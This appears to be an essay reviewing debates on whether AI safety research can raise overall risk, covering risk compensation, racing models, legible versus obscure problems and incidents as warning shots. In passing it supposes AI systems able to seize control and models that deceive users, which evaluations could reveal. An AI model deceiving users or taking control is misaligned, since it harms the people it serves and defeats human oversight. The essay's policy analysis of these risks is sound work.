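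Oddly, safety research therefore helps most when developers care least about safety. Careful developers are holding back, and the research gives them a reason to stop holding back. Modeling Cooperation considers it very unlikely in practice that a safety breakthrough would raise total risk, since that requires restrictive assumptions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) reaches a similar result for countries racing to deploy new technologies. It finds that safety work on the riskiest versions of a technology achieves less, or even backfires, if no country is deploying those versions yet.

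Trammell expects compensation to be partial in most cases. When researchers measure attempts to make things safer, they usually find some improvement, and many studies in other fields have found little or no compensation. The strongest evidence for a large effect comes from NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win the race. Frontier AI resembles racing more than commuting. People also take time to adjust, which gives a period of lower risk but makes compensation harder to detect.

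One commenter on Trammell's notes said compensation needs "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers hold back a lot because of safety. The commenter saw little sign of that and thought it might never come, in which case safety research does only good. Trammell agreed that there was not much restraint at the time but saw a good chance of more later. Developers have shown some restraint in 2026. OpenAI paused training, and Anthropic held back its Mythos models until it had stronger safeguards. The safeguards allowed the release, as Trammell's model would predict, but the release didn't necessarily make the world less safe.

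*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides a more hopeful model. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. There is no risk if the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both companies could lose all future profits in a disaster. Faster safety progress makes the companies more likely to keep pace with the threshold instead of racing, partly because they can grow faster without taking any risk.

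But a lower chance of disaster above the threshold makes racing more attractive. By this logic, research that raises the level at which AI is safe encourages restraint, while research that only makes it less dangerous to exceed that level encourages racing. Raising the level doesn't guarantee restraint, because both companies may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can.

Trammell advises favoring research that improves the safety of systems developers would release anyway, and that does less for the more capable systems they are holding back out of fear. This conflicts with the advice on crowding out, because developers already have good commercial reasons to make systems safer before selling them.

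### Visible problems and hidden ones

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the choice of research topic. Some problems are obvious to company leaders and governments, who are unlikely to allow a release until somebody solves them. Others are obscure enough that leaders would go ahead anyway. Solving an obvious problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. Wei Dai concludes that making an obscure problem obvious is almost as good as solving it.

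A commenter doubted that leaders stop for obvious problems. In 2025, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders don't stop, solving obvious problems doesn't shorten any delay, so it is useful without a downside. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that leaders sometimes stop, but each pause lasted two weeks or less. Another commenter noted that problems become obvious gradually, and that working on a half-understood problem is a good way to help others see it.

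### Who uses the results

The effect of a safety method also depends on who adopts it. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself. An AI that always obeys its user or always tells the truth can still help someone build a dangerous AI. Critch wants researchers to think through how companies and governments will use their results, but doesn't tell them to stop their work.

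One commenter on *Safety isn't safety without a social model* accepted that an obedient AI could still do terrible harm, but thought obedience was still worth working on. If AI is more likely to destroy the world because nobody can control it than because the wrong people control it, better control helps on average, whoever ends up using it. Another commenter made an exception for research that shows people the danger, such as demonstrations of how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards. So the disagreement is partly about which kind of disaster is more likely, and a funder has to take a view on that.

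*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (2026) argues that without regulation, only careful developers adopt costly safeguards, which slow them down and let reckless developers pull ahead and attract more investment.

Suppose two developers are equally likely to lead. The careful one has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it leads, and the reckless one has a 30% chance, so the overall risk is 20%. A new safeguard halves the careful developer's risk to 5% but also slows that developer down. If the careful developer now leads only 30% of the time, the overall risk rises to 22.5%. The safeguard reduces the overall risk only if the careful developer still leads more than 40% of the time.

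The post's weakest premise, by its own account, is that careful developers are slower. Some safety methods speed up the developers that adopt them, as RLHF did by making models more useful, so a careful developer gains ground by adopting such a method first. Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful developer, has stayed at the frontier. The argument is more convincing for safeguards with a continuing cost, such as OpenAI's new monitoring. The post recommends spending more on policy, so that every developer has to meet the same standard. That would also help with risk compensation, since a legal limit on risk stops developers from offsetting every safety gain by taking more risks.

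### Small incidents as warnings

Since the break-in at Hugging Face, some people in AI safety have argued that research can also do harm by preventing minor incidents. Incidents alert companies, governments and the public to the risk, prompting more safety work and stricter rules. Incidents then become rarer, so people worry less and do less. On this view, a subsidy that prevents visible failures mostly replaces effort that the failures would have prompted, even if it displaces nobody's spending at first.

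For example, a government might pass a strict law only after ten serious incidents. At five incidents a year, the law comes after two years. If subsidized research halves that rate, the law comes after four years, and the country still has ten incidents before it passes. If AI systems become able to seize control in the third year, the research has done harm by delaying the law, because the next failure might leave no one able to pass it.

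People who make this argument exempt ambitious alignment work that would matter only for much more capable systems, and research on how to verify a treaty. They also want strong controls in place once AI is capable of taking over if uncontrolled. And they admit that the thermostat is slow and uneven, so the response to an incident may be too weak or too strong.

*Preparing for a warning shot* supports the political half of the argument. Mandatory oversight, limits on deployment and pauses may look impossible until a concrete failure changes which worries people consider reasonable. The Hugging Face break-in changed OpenAI's behavior within weeks. But it caused far less damage than what people usually call a disaster, so it is also evidence that a warning doesn't have to be one.

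The thermostat also depends on people drawing the right lesson from a disaster. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* argues that a disaster doesn't become a warning unless people already understand what it would mean. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an incident works as a warning only if it surprises people, they blame AI for it, and it turns them against further development. Otherwise they might conclude that their country needs better AI sooner. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a clear disaster would almost certainly involve a much less intelligent system than the ones its authors fear most. It advises acting on the warnings that already exist.

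Governments may not need a disaster. *Warning shots*, a post written after the break-in, calls it "grim" to hope for one and notes that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. One reader replied that most people's beliefs about AI are emotional and that logic alone won't change them, but that vivid fictional scenarios could take the place of a real catastrophe.

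Some safety research itself produces warnings. Better monitoring would have revealed OpenAI's problems sooner. Evaluations and controlled demonstrations can show that a model deceives users before it harms them. The thermostat argument is therefore weak against research that detects failures, provided developers publish what they find, but stronger against research that removes the visible symptoms.

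Incidents also hurt people. That harm is certain, while the benefit of the warning depends on political reactions that nobody can predict. Nobody who lets an incident happen can control how large it becomes, either. A developer with a working safeguard should therefore use it. A funder choosing between two research programs has more freedom, and can reasonably prefer the one that exposes problems over the one that hides them, because exposing problems through research doesn't require anyone to get hurt.
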